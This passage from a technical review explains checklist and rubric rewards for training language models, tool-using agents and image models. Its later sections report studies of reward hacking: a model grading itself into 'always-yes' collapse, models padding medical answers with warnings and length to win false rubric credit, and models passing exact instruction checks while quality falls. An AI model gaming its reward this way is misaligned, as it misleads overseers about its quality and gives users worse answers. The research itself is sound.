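An agent could avoid some of these guesses by asking the user. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter didn't allow this, because many agents work in the background, where interruptions are unwelcome. They suggest measuring separately how well an agent can ask good questions.

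A checklist that doesn't allow for questions can penalize an agent for asking a sensible one. In another *RubricBench* example, a user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years but gives no interest rate. In one response, the agent asks for the rate. In the other, it assumes 3% and calculates an amount. The generated list checked the arithmetic, so the response asking for the rate failed. The human-written list required the agent to identify the missing information, ask for it and avoid calculating with guessed figures.

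The human list may be too strict here. Many users would prefer a response that calculates an example at 3%, clearly labels the rate as an assumption and asks for the real one, but that response would fail the item on guessed figures. An item that accepts either a question or a clearly stated assumption would be fairer.

Whether an agent should ask also depends on how much harm a wrong guess would do. The user in the AirPods scenario may have made the right side louder because of hearing loss, but the agent can easily reverse a change to the volume, whereas it can't restore a deleted file that had no backup. For deletions, payments and messages to other people, a checklist can include an item on whether the agent got confirmation first, even if the instruction doesn't mention it.

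### Items that forbid harm

Prohibitions can cover expectations that are hard to list as demands. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter include items such as not deleting files that the user marked as favorites. But an agent that does nothing satisfies every prohibition, so it gets a partial-credit score of 0.5 on a checklist with two demands and two prohibitions. Negative weights avoid this because they award nothing for the absence of harm.

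Negative weights cause problems when items are carelessly worded. For the question from the person in labor, Dhole and Agichtein show a list that a model generated without examples. Five items have positive points totaling 17, and five have negative points totaling −17. One negative item, worth −5 points, is "Avoids suggesting any home management of complications without professional care". Read literally, it deducts points from a response that avoids the harm. All five negative items have this mistake, so a perfect response would score (17 − 17)/17 = 0, while a response that met the five demands and also did all five harmful things would score 1.

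Other lists probably had the same problem, since physicians' responses averaged slightly below zero when scored with lists written without examples. Examples seem to help, because the list generated by the retrieval method for this question has the mistake in only one of its five negative items. A script could also flag negative items that begin with "avoids" or "does not" before anyone uses the list.

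## Training experiments with checklist scores as the reward

A faulty checklist item distorts a benchmark score, and if the checklist is used as a training reward, the model also learns from the error. Training on checklist scores has still improved models for text, tool use and images. The clearest failure occurred when a model graded its own work.

### How a score changes a model

One way to train on checklist scores is to have the model write two responses to an instruction, then make the higher-scoring one more likely relative to the other. The usual algorithm is direct preference optimization (DPO).

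The other way is to use the score directly as a reward. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model makes several attempts at the same instruction, and each attempt is compared with the rest of its group:

advantage = (score − group average) / spread of the group's scores

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose four attempts at the hotel reviews meet 7, 6, 6 and 5 of the eight items. The average score is 0.75, so training makes the first attempt more likely and the last less likely, while the middle two have no effect. Ranking would pair the first attempt with the last and record only which was better, so a gap of two items would count the same as a gap of five.

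### Reinforcement Learning from Checklist Feedback

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* introduced Reinforcement Learning from Checklist Feedback (RLCF), which ranks pairs. The instructions are 130,000 real user requests from WildChat, a collection of conversations with chatbots. Training has five steps:

1. Four small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, answer each instruction. Their answers vary in quality.
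2. The much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct reads the answers and writes a checklist of the ways a response could fail, with a weight for each item.
3. The model in training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, writes two new responses. The 72B model scores each response on each item 25 times, from 0 to 100, and the 25 scores are averaged. If code can settle an item exactly, a program also gives it 0 or 100, and the item's score is the average of the two results.
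4. The researchers keep the 40% of pairs that differ most on at least one item.
5. The response with the higher weighted average becomes the preferred one, and DPO trains the model on these pairs.

Averaging the program's result with the judge's weakens the exact check. If a program correctly finds that a keyword is missing and the judge still gives 90, the item scores 45 instead of 0. But averaging also lets the judge make up for a bad program. For a request to translate a greeting into Spanish, one response was correct and the other was a jumble of several languages. The program passed both, but the judge, using the checklist, gave the correct response 95.2 and the jumble 0. Without a checklist, the same judge gave both responses 100.

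The table compares RLCF with three other sources of preferences. Skywork and ArmoRM are reward models that other teams trained to predict which response people prefer. FollowBench adds up to five constraints to an instruction, and its column shows how often a response met all of them. In Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, a model compares responses to general requests with those of another system. The AlpacaEval figures are adjusted for response length.

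| Source of preferences | IFEval average | InFoBench | FollowBench, strict | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| RLCF | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 37.1 |
| Skywork | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
| Same judge, no checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 33.4 |

RLCF was the only method that improved all five results. The last row is the most useful comparison because it uses the same 72B judge and also averages 25 scores, but each score rates the whole response. Training on those scores made the model slightly worse on every test. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since RLCF also had the program checks and collected 25 scores for every checklist item, which is several times as much judging.

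The gains are uneven. Nearly all of the improvement on InFoBench came from the harder instructions, where the score rose from 76.0 to 84.0. On IFEval, the benchmark that Zhou and colleagues built from requirements that code can check, the strict results barely changed (72.5 to 72.6 for whole prompts). The IFEval average rose because of the looser test, which doesn't penalize bold marks or extra opening or closing lines. The Skywork reward model was far ahead on AlpacaEval, so a reward model may still be the better choice for general conversation.

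RLCF also did less well when it started from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which hasn't been trained to follow instructions. It raised the strict FollowBench rate from 38.8 to 51.7, but ordinary fine-tuning on WildChat conversations reached 55.8. RLCF reached 55.3 without the program checks, so they seem to have hurt the base model, although they helped the instruction-tuned model (75.3 with them and 73.8 without).

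Checklist scores were also weak at judging safety. On RewardBench, which tests whether a score picks the response that people preferred, they were right on 71.4% of the safety pairs, compared with 93.0% for Skywork. In *RubricBench*, generated lists often required the content that a harmful request asked for, which may explain the weakness. The RLCF researchers warn that their method is not a substitute for safety training. Skywork and ArmoRM also predicted preferences better than the checklist on most of the other parts of RewardBench, yet both made the model worse on IFEval and FollowBench. Agreement with human preferences is therefore a poor guide to how well a reward will train a model.

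### Lists written with and without sample answers

The RLCF researchers also had the 72B model write checklists from the instruction alone. People compared these with checklists written using sample answers for 50 easy InFoBench instructions, and GPT-4o did the same for all 500. Each pair of figures gives the result for the instruction-only checklists first.

| Quality of the list | Rated by people | Rated by GPT-4o |
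|---|---|---|
| Preferred overall | 38.0% / 56.0% | 40.6% / 51.2% |
| Objective | 88.5 / 91.9 | 88.9 / 89.7 |
| Comprehensive | 74.0 / 82.0 | 69.2 / 64.8 |
| Atomic | 68.0 / 90.0 | 98.6 / 99.0 |

GPT-4o and the human raters both preferred the lists written with sample answers, but they disagreed about which lists were more comprehensive. The samples may help with easy instructions but distract the model from some requirements of longer ones. GPT-4o may also be a poor judge of lists, since it rated nearly all of them atomic while people saw a large difference in how atomic they were. Its ratings for the 50 instructions that people rated would help distinguish between these explanations.

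Training with checklists written from the instruction alone did just as well on InFoBench (84.3), but it reached only 72.8 on FollowBench and left the IFEval score slightly below its starting point. Flawed answers therefore seem to help in writing checklists, as they did when Tkachenko and colleagues used deliberately weak responses to find missing items.

The researchers added an item to every list to stop the early drift toward overviews, and it has the maximum weight of 100. The item isn't atomic, since it covers both relevance and tone. A response that answers the question in the wrong tone could therefore lose credit on the item meant to catch responses that don't answer at all. The drift is an observation from early runs, so it is hard to tell how common it was or how much the item helped.

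### The cost of scoring

Training the 7B model took about three hours on eight H100 processors, but scoring the responses took 92 hours on the same hardware. Reducing the number of scores per item from 25 to five cut scoring time to 40 hours. Results on IFEval and InFoBench stayed about the same, but the gains on FollowBench became less consistent, especially for constraints on content and situation, which are harder to judge.

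The choice of pairs mattered less. Selecting them by the difference in total score worked about as well as selecting them by the largest difference on any one item, as long as the researchers discarded no more than 40% of the pairs. Discarding 90% hurt the results under both rules. The similarity between the rules is reassuring, because the single-item rule can select a pair in which one response is much better on one item but worse on most of the others, and training then favors the response that failed that item.

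### Using the score directly

Dash and colleagues trained Command R7B, a small model from Cohere, using GRPO with checklist scores as the reward. DeepSeek-R1 wrote a checklist, usually of five to eight items, for each of 56,339 prompts, and a separate model answered the items. The prompts contain the same 25 types of requirement as IFEval, so code could measure the results exactly, even though training never used code checks.

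After 500 steps, the IFEval score had risen from 73.9% to 84.2% with GPT-OSS-20B as the verifier and to 85.0% with GPT-OSS-120B. A model trained with the exact code as its reward reached 88.9%. The 11.1-point gain with GPT-OSS-120B is much larger than RLCF's 1.3 points, but the training prompts were much closer to the test. The two studies also used different models and algorithms, so they don't show that direct rewards work better than ranking.

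The training didn't damage other skills. Scores on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 87.6% to 90.2% with the larger verifier, although the training data contained no mathematics. Fine-tuning the same model on responses written by GPT-OSS-120B raised its IFEval score to 81.9% but lowered its MATH500 score to 83.6%.

To find out whether the list or the verifier mattered more, Dash and colleagues changed one at a time and measured IFEval after 200 steps:

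| Who wrote the list | GPT-OSS-20B as verifier | GPT-OSS-120B as verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Command R7B before training | 75.1% | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.4% | 84.0% |
| Nobody (the prompt's true requirements) | 85.9% | 86.6% |

With the true requirements and exact code, the model scored 87.2%. With DeepSeek-R1's lists and GPT-OSS-20B as the verifier, it scored 4.8 points lower. Correct lists closed 3.5 points of that gap, and the remaining 1.3 came from the verifier's errors. With the larger verifier, list errors accounted for 2.6 points and verifier errors for 0.6. Errors in the lists therefore lowered the score more than the verifier's errors did. This comparison probably exaggerates the faults in DeepSeek-R1's lists, because items about content earn no credit on IFEval, however sensible they are.

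The comparison with a holistic reward fits the variance theorem, which favors checklists when single verdicts are unreliable. With GPT-OSS-20B, the checklist reward led to 84.2% and the holistic reward to 80.8%. With GPT-OSS-120B, the checklist reward led to 85.0% and the holistic reward to 85.6%, a difference too small to mean much because each figure is the best of several runs with different learning rates.

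The holistic reward worked surprisingly well, given that GPT-OSS-120B accepted only 55% of the responses that the code judged correct. One reason may be that GPT-OSS-120B also judged content. If a prompt asks for two science fiction books, for example, it might reject *1984* as political fiction, while the code only counts the books. Such a verdict counts as an error on IFEval but can still be useful for training. The verifier's error rates also meet the condition under which, in Rad and colleagues' model, random errors mainly slow learning.

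### When a model grades itself

Running a separate verifier takes additional computing power, so Dash and colleagues tried having Command R7B answer the checklist questions about its own responses. The model's IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% by training step 400, while the reward it gave itself rose.

When the same model writes the responses and verifies them, each update also changes the verifier. The model can then raise its reward as easily by becoming more likely to answer "yes" as by writing better responses, and it ends up approving almost everything. Dash and colleagues call this always-yes collapse. With a separate verifier, the model can raise its reward only by changing what it writes. A model that checks its own work is also likely to overlook its typical mistakes.

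Another of their runs helps separate these two problems. It used a fixed copy of the untrained model as the verifier, and after 200 steps the score was 73.8%, almost the same as at the start. Training with a weak verifier that shared the model's blind spots didn't improve the model, but it didn't cause a collapse either. The collapse therefore seems to happen only when the verifier changes during training. A separately trained verifier such as IF-CRITIC, which can also supply rewards, avoids this as long as it stays fixed.

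Dash and colleagues added four safeguards:

- The model answers each item several times, and the item passes only if at least 75% of the answers are "yes". With three answers, all three must be "yes", and with eight, six are enough.
- It also trains as a verifier on items with known correct answers.
- It trains on items from its own recent responses as well, using its votes as labels when they are clear enough. At least 75% "yes" counts as met, and at most 37.5% as unmet.
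- When a response fails any item, a penalty discourages "yes" answers about that response.

The penalty is a blunt tool. If the hotel response fails only because one review is too long, the penalty also applies to the seven correct "yes" answers. This may be why a weaker penalty worked better:

| Safeguards | IFEval after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 73.9% |
| Known answers, three votes, strong penalty | 74.8% |
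| Same, with a weaker penalty | 75.6% |
| Same, with the model's recent responses added | 76.3% |
| Same, with eight votes instead of three | 77.0% |

The best version gained 3.1 points, far less than the model gained with a separate verifier, although the verifier runs were longer. It also needed correctly labelled items, which many tasks lack. The runs with safeguards lasted only 100 steps, and the model without them was still getting worse much later than that, so the safeguards may only delay the collapse. Dash and colleagues list longer training as future work.

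### Agents that use tools

An agent can receive its reward at the end of a task or at points along the way. *CM2* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared these options for an agent that uses software tools over several exchanges with a user, called turns. One turn can contain many steps.

GPT-5 wrote the checklists from finished example trajectories, at a cost of about $0.10 each. Every item has a yes/no question, a quotation from the example, a pass condition and a weight, and it can depend on other items. In one example, the payment on a van exceeds the user's $500 target, and the agent passes an item with a weight of 0.2 if it offers cheaper options instead of writing the caption. Some items are mandatory because the user's next message comes from the example and wouldn't make sense if the agent had done something else. The attempt ends if the agent fails a mandatory item.

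Rosset and colleagues worried that a checklist would be tailored to the attempt it scores. Writing the list from an example avoids this, but the agent could lose credit for a good solution that differs from the example, or have its attempt cut short.

The training data involved more than 5,000 tools, none of which had to work. If the agent made exactly the same call as in the example, it received the recorded result. Otherwise, a language model generated a plausible one. A model of the same size, with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active at a time, answered the checklist items.

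Suppose an agent earns 0.8 of the credit in its first turn and 0.4 in its second. There are three ways to assign the reward:

- **By trajectory:** every step gets the average, 0.6.
- **By turn:** steps in the first turn get 0.8, and steps in the second get 0.4.
- **By step:** each step gets credit for the items it could have helped to meet.

Each reward is then compared with those of other attempts at the same task. Rewarding each step shows the agent which actions helped, and it produced the fastest early progress, but training then collapsed, earlier and more severely than with rewards for whole turns. Rewards for whole trajectories were slower at first but kept improving the agent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that errors by the verifier and the simulated tools average out over a whole trajectory, while rewards for single steps pass more of them on to the model. They measured progress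 with the same verifier that supplied the reward, so the training curves show which method was stable but not how good the agents became.

The final version, which rewards whole trajectories, did better on outside benchmarks than imitating the same examples:

| Model | τ²-Bench | BFCL-V4, several turns | BFCL-V4, web search | ToolSandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B model after initial fine-tuning | 18.6 | 19.4 | 14.0 | 56.2 |
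| Then fine-tuned on the 8,000 examples | 18.4 | 26.8 | 13.5 | 55.3 |
| Or trained with checklist rewards on them | 26.8 | 36.5 | 27.5 | 68.2 |
| The 30B verifier itself | 32.0 | 34.3 | 20.5 | 65.2 |

The trained agent scored higher than the verifier on three of the four tests, which suggests that training with a verifier can make an agent better at tasks than the verifier itself. The agent scored lower than the verifier on τ²-Bench, where tasks can take up to 200 turns, while training runs were limited to 30.

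In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained another 8B model on 5,000 dialogues that used τ²-Bench's airline and retail tools. Its average score rose from 32.0 to 41.4, compared with 32.8 for fine-tuning on the same kind of data. Its score on telecom tasks, which the training data didn't cover, also rose from 22.4 to 37.0.

Reinforcement learning with a checklist beat imitation in the comparisons. None of them included a holistic reward, so some of the gain could come from reinforcement learning itself rather than the checklist. The main run also took a lot of compute, at 680 hours on 64 processors.

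### Images: from filtering to corrections

The first training experiments with question lists for images came before RLCF and used the lists to filter training data, not to rank outputs or as a direct reward. In *DreamSync*, Sun, Fu, Hu and colleagues (2023) had an image model make eight pictures for each of 28,250 prompts. A verifier, BLIP-2, answered TIFA-style questions about the pictures, and a second model rated their appearance. The researchers kept pictures for which BLIP-2 answered more than 90% of the questions correctly and the appearance rating was high enough. They then fine-tuned the image model on the best-looking of these for each prompt. They did this three times.

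For the image model SDXL, training raised the share of TIFA questions answered correctly from 83.5% to 85.2%, and the share of pictures with every answer correct from 45.5% to 49.2%. The researchers had used BLIP-2 both to choose the training pictures and to measure this gain, so they repeated the test with PaLI and saw a similar improvement, from 90.1% to 92.0%. People answering questions about 1,060 prompts judged that 74.3% of requirements were met, up from 70.9%.

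More recent work uses the answers directly as a reward. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026), a model writes each prompt's checklist before training starts, so only the verifier has to run alongside the model being trained. The verifier can answer "yes", "no" or "irrelevant", where "irrelevant" means that the question doesn't apply or can't be answered from the picture.

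A score doesn't identify which requirement the image model missed. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* introduces a method called Hindsight Twins, which uses the checklist answers themselves. If the prompt is "four brown monkeys" and the picture shows three, a critic, Qwen3-VL-32B, identifies the mistake and writes a more explicit prompt. The new prompt also adds details nobody requested, such as a mossy log and sunset light, and an image model that learns from the whole prompt learns those details too.

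The method therefore fills in the critic's prompt twice, once with "four brown monkeys" and once with "three brown monkeys". An image model works by repeatedly predicting how to turn a noisy picture into a clearer one. Training moves its prediction toward this target:

target = prediction for the user's prompt + strength × (prediction with "four" − prediction with "three")

Both versions include the log and the sunset, so subtracting one prediction from the other mostly removes them, and what remains corrects the number of monkeys.

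The table shows results on GenEval 2 prompts held out of training. The first figure in each pair is the geometric Soft-TIFA score from the benchmark's usual verifier, which belongs to the same Qwen family as the critic. The second is from the unrelated verifier, InternVL3.5-38B.

| Image model | Before training | Share of questions met as the reward | Hindsight Twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 33.9 / 50.4 | 33.3 / 50.4 | 45.3 / 59.2 |
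| SD3.5-M | 19.6 / 35.4 | 19.8 / 36.0 | 30.7 / 47.9 |
| FLUX.2-klein | 23.5 / 40.9 | 23.0 / 40.5 | 25.4 / 43.9 |

The gains also appear under the independent verifier, although they are small for FLUX.2-klein. Using the share of questions met as the reward produced almost no gain, but the test put this method at a disadvantage because the model made only one picture per prompt, and such methods normally compare several. With four pictures per prompt, it took more than three times as long as Hindsight Twins and still scored 11 points lower on Qwen-Image-2512.

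### Unrequested habits

The researchers tested whether image models learn the critic's habits by telling the critic to add warm sunset light to every prompt it rewrote. InternVL3.5-38B then checked the trained models' pictures for sunset light. The table compares Hindsight Twins with a similar method that subtracts the mistake in the user's own words, so the critic's additions don't cancel out. Each pair of figures gives the Soft-TIFA score and the share of pictures with sunset light.

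| Image model | Before training | Additions not canceled | Hindsight Twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 31.8 / 1.4% | 37.6 / 98.6% | 49.3 / 1.2% |
| SD3.5-M | 19.6 / 2.2% | 16.0 / 99.6% | 30.2 / 2.4% |
| FLUX.2-klein | 23.5 / 2.7% | 26.7 / 89.9% | 25.4 / 2.1% |

(The Qwen-Image-2512 models in this table trained on the same prompts that they were tested on, so their scores aren't comparable with those in the previous table.)

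Someone who chose by checklist score alone would pick the wrong model in the FLUX.2-klein row. The method that put a sunset in about 90% of the pictures scored higher than Hindsight Twins, because no question on the checklist penalizes light that nobody requested.

Random mistakes by the critic did much less damage than consistent ones. When the researchers replaced half of its valid critiques with critiques of other pictures, the Hindsight Twins score on SD3.5-M fell only from 30.9 to 28.4. Consistent mistakes do more damage because they push every picture in the same direction, while mistakes that vary from prompt to prompt tend to cancel out during training.

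Hindsight Twins may introduce a bias of its own, toward plain backgrounds. With the ordinary critic, the share of SD3.5-M's pictures with a plain background rose from 62.2% to 76.2%, and to 82.9% after three more rounds of training. The researchers present this as a strength, because the competing methods filled plain backgrounds with scenery, but a user who wants a natural setting might see it as a fault. The change was visible only because one of the four style questions was about backgrounds, and the models may have picked up other biases that none of the questions covered.

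## Experiments that measure exploitation of the checklist

Reward hacking can exploit either the verifier or the checklist. A model exploits the verifier when it finds wording that gets a "yes" for an item it hasn't met. It exploits the checklist when it meets the items but gets worse at something no item covers. In the hotel example, a vague summary that the verifier accepts as covering the key points exploits the verifier, while ten reviews copied from only two exploit the checklist. A better verifier would reject the vague summary but would still have to pass the copied reviews.

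Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, designed an experiment that measures the two separately.

### One verifier for training and three for checking

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained with GRPO on medical and science questions. Each question had a rubric of weighted yes/no criteria from RubricHub, a collection of automatically generated rubrics. The reward was the weighted share of criteria that the training verifier accepted. The verifier was either GPT-4o-mini (weak) or GPT-OSS-120B (strong), and there were four runs, one for each combination of subject and verifier.

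At regular checkpoints, a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) scored the same responses on the same criteria as the training verifier. Only the verifier differed, so it had to be the source of any gap between the two scores. In a second comparison, the panel models judged the trained model's responses against the original model's without seeing the rubric. If the panel favors the trained model with the rubric and the original model without it, the flaw is probably in the rubric.

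The table shows how accurate the training verifiers were on fixed sets of responses. The last column is the F1 score against the judgments of medical or science experts, averaged over met and unmet items.

| Training verifier | Subject | Agreement with the panel | Items wrongly accepted | F1 against experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 76.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 74.5 |
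| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 80.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 80.1 |

The panel models scored between 79.4 and 81.3 against the experts, so GPT-OSS-120B was about as close to human judgement as the panel that checked it. The panel may therefore be wrong when it rejects something GPT-OSS-120B accepted. The panel also isn't fully independent, because OpenAI made GPT-5.4 and both training verifiers.

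### The exploitation rate

The exploitation rate measures how much of the model's newest credit is false. Of the criteria that the training verifier has started to accept since the last checkpoint, 25 steps earlier, it is the weighted share that all three panel models reject:

exploitation rate = (sum of w × N × J) / (sum of w × N)

Here w is a criterion's weight. N is 1 if the training verifier accepts the criterion now but didn't at the last checkpoint, and 0 otherwise. J is 1 if all three panel models reject it, and 0 otherwise.

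Suppose the verifier starts to accept four of the hotel items. Two have a weight of 1 each, the item on the five-and-five split has a weight of 2, and the item on whether the summary captures the key points has a weight of 3. All three panel models reject the summary item, and two of the three reject the split item. Only items that all three reject count toward the exploitation rate, so it is 3/7, or 43%. Under a majority rule, it would be 5/7, or 71%.

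Mahmoud and colleagues therefore call their figures lower bounds. That is correct only if the panel is right whenever it is unanimous. The panel's unanimous rejections had an F1 score of about 80 against the experts' labels, so some of the rejections were probably wrong.

The rate also doesn't measure the amount of false credit. If 39 of the 100 items a verifier newly accepts are false, and later 13 of 20 are, the rate rises from 39% to 65% even though there is less new false credit. As a model runs out of things to learn, items that flip between "yes" and "no" by chance also make up more of the new credit. The rate therefore needs to be read together with the panel's scores.

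### Weak and strong verifiers

With the weak verifier, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The panel therefore rejected most of the new credit in science from the first checkpoint onward. With the strong verifier, the rate showed no upward trend, staying between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science.

The panel's scores support this reading. In medicine, the weak verifier's score kept rising, while the panel's score for the same responses rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then fell to 0.36. The model learned something useful before it began to gain mostly false credit.

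The pattern was similar on HealthBench, where physicians wrote the criteria and GPT-4.1 did the grading. The medical model trained with the weak verifier improved its score from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The model trained with the strong verifier reached 0.319 and finished at 0.316.

Larger models had the same problem. In models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate in medicine also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. However, Mahmoud and colleagues trained each combination only once, so the study can't show how much the results would vary between runs.

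*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found the same divergence in other models. It also used GPT-4o-mini as the verifier during training, and it used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to check the responses every 20 steps. For an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the hard part of HealthBench, the score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini rose to 72%. On ResearchQA, a benchmark of research questions, the score from Claude fell about 22 points from its peak.

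Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias in either judge can't explain this. If Claude were just stricter, its curve would be lower, but it wouldn't turn downward while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising. On the hard HealthBench questions late in training, the share of all criteria that GPT-4o-mini accepted and Claude rejected was 40% for the 8B model and 58% for a 1.7B model. This isn't a fully independent replication, because the study used the same weak verifier and rubric collection, and both teams include researchers at Scale AI.

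### Three kinds of verifier error

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training verifier accepted a criterion and the whole panel rejected it. GPT-5.4 described the structure of each error in one sentence, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions. The examples below use criteria similar to those in the rubrics and invented responses.

| Kind of error | Share | Criterion | What the response contains |
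|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound item | 36.0% | Says that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy, and that this dilutes the blood | Only the rise in plasma volume |
| Inferring something unstated | 34.6% | Advises the user to consult a doctor | A remark that the condition can be serious |
| Accepting a related idea | 29.4% | Discusses treatment options | A discussion of prevention |

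The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions were almost the same for both and barely changed between subjects or during training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the errors occur because rubrics are hard to check, not because of weaknesses specific to one model.

The method may exaggerate this similarity. The prompt stated that the verifier had been fooled and asked GPT-5.4 why, so the answers couldn't identify cases where the panel was wrong. The way one model describes errors could also make different verifiers look alike.

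Some of these verifier errors result from how the checklist was written. In 32.9% of the errors, a criterion joined two requirements and the verifier accepted a response that met only one. In another 16.6%, the response made the main claim but left out a reason or qualification that the criterion also required. About half of the errors therefore involved criteria that weren't atomic.

### A warning sign that needs no verifier

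Calling three large models at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a cheaper sign that training had stopped helping. They show the model the rubric and have it write responses, then calculate how likely the same model would be to write them without the rubric. The "self-internalization gap" is the average difference per token:

gap = log-probability without the rubric − log-probability with the rubric

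If the two values are −0.9 and −0.6, the gap is −0.3. If training raises the first to −0.7 and leaves the second unchanged, the gap shrinks to −0.1, which means that what the model writes without the rubric is now closer to what it would write with it.

The untrained model had plenty of room to improve in medicine, where the panel scored it 0.75 when the model could see the rubric and 0.25 when it couldn't. In all four runs, the gap followed the panel's score closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The training verifier's score peaked at or near the end of every run, so it didn't indicate that training should stop earlier.

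The gap compares the model with the rubric, so it can't reveal a fault in the rubric. In the medical run with the strong verifier, the gap kept shrinking to the end, although judges who didn't see the rubric thought the responses had become worse.

### When the list rewards the wrong thing

In that run, judges with the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Judges without it preferred the original model on 78.4%. The same three models served as judges both times. Without the rubric, they rated the responses from 1 to 7:

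| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

All three judges saw completeness rise and factual correctness, conciseness and relevance fall. The average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

The rubrics help explain why. Mahmoud and colleagues had a model classify 12,956 criteria by what they checked. Criteria that required a response to include something carried about 90% of the weight, while those that required it to be correct throughout or to leave something out carried less than 9%.

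| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific statement is present | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Several named things are present | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| A safety warning is present | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| A topic is mentioned | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Something unwanted is absent | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
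| The statements are correct | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

Safety warnings rose the most, and a model can add the same warning to almost any medical answer. The criteria for specific statements do reward some accuracy, since the required statement is usually true. But a response that contains that statement and three false ones loses no points unless another criterion covers the false ones. Listing the facts an answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead someone.

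This explanation rests on correlations. When the trained model met more of the criteria for including something, its responses to the same prompt tended to be longer (0.53) and to contain more claims (0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20). Nobody tested the cause directly by training a second model on rubrics with different weights.

The share of claims that were wrong was almost uncorrelated with meeting these criteria (−0.01). Longer answers contained more errors mainly because they contained more claims. The instructions for the judges without a rubric defined factual correctness by the number of errors, with five or more earning the lowest rating, so a response that tripled in length at the same error rate would lose points for accuracy.

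Those instructions also required a long list with several errors to score below a shorter, fully accurate response. The judges without the rubric therefore followed their own short rubric, which favored brevity and penalized errors. Those priorities are sensible for medical advice, but another prompt could have produced a smaller gap, and no physicians compared the pairs.

The conflict was much weaker on HealthBench, where 22.5% of the weight is on correctness or on avoiding something. The trained model's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. Among the 718 prompts with a clear winner both ways, judges with the rubric favored the trained model on 68%, and judges without it favored the original on 57%. The weights may explain the smaller conflict, but the questions were also different and the responses grew less, to 3,444 characters.

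The quality ratings also allow a rough comparison of the harm done by the verifier and by the list. In medicine, overall quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak verifier and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. Switching to the strong verifier therefore removed more than half of the loss in both subjects. Dash and colleagues found the opposite on IFEval, where faults in the list did more harm than the verifier's errors. Their verifiers were stronger than GPT-4o-mini, and their items about word counts and formats were probably easier to judge than medical claims.

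Responses also grew longer in *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026), which trained a small Qwen model on one set of medical rubrics with five different judges. Each judge read the whole rubric and gave a single grade. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, 97% of the trained model's responses reached a limit of 4,000 characters, compared with 4% before training. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, only 16% did. The choice of judge therefore affects how much longer responses become, even when the rubric stays the same.

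### Exploitation with exact checks

Mahmoud and colleagues studied question answering, where a rubric mostly describes what a good answer should contain. Research on instruction following gives a clearer example of checklist exploitation, because code can check many of the requirements exactly.

*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) used IFBench, a benchmark that adds requirements, such as including an exact count of numbers, to ordinary requests. Programs check only the added requirements. Yoon and colleagues trained five versions of small models with these checks as the reward, then had GPT-5.6 Sol rate from 1 to 10 how well each response answered the request. On average, training raised the share of responses that passed the checks from 27.0% to 44.9% but lowered the quality rating from 4.51 to 2.96.

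Part of that drop could come from obeying a difficult requirement. An explanation that must contain exactly five numbers may be worse than one without the restriction. But the trained models also did worse on three benchmarks with broader checklists, where they beat their untrained versions in only 14 of 45 comparisons.

Large models can give responses of this kind too. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 9.33 out of 10 for its response to one request. When the request also required exactly five numbers, its response contained little besides those numbers, and it passed the check but scored only 2.00. Among the leading models that Yoon and colleagues tested, those that passed more checks tended to have lower quality ratings.

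*LIFT* (2026) tracked the length of a 7B model's responses during training with a reward that depended only on the added requirements. The median response shrank from 114 words to 18 by step 390. By then, 38% of all responses scored at least 0.8 with fewer than 30 words.

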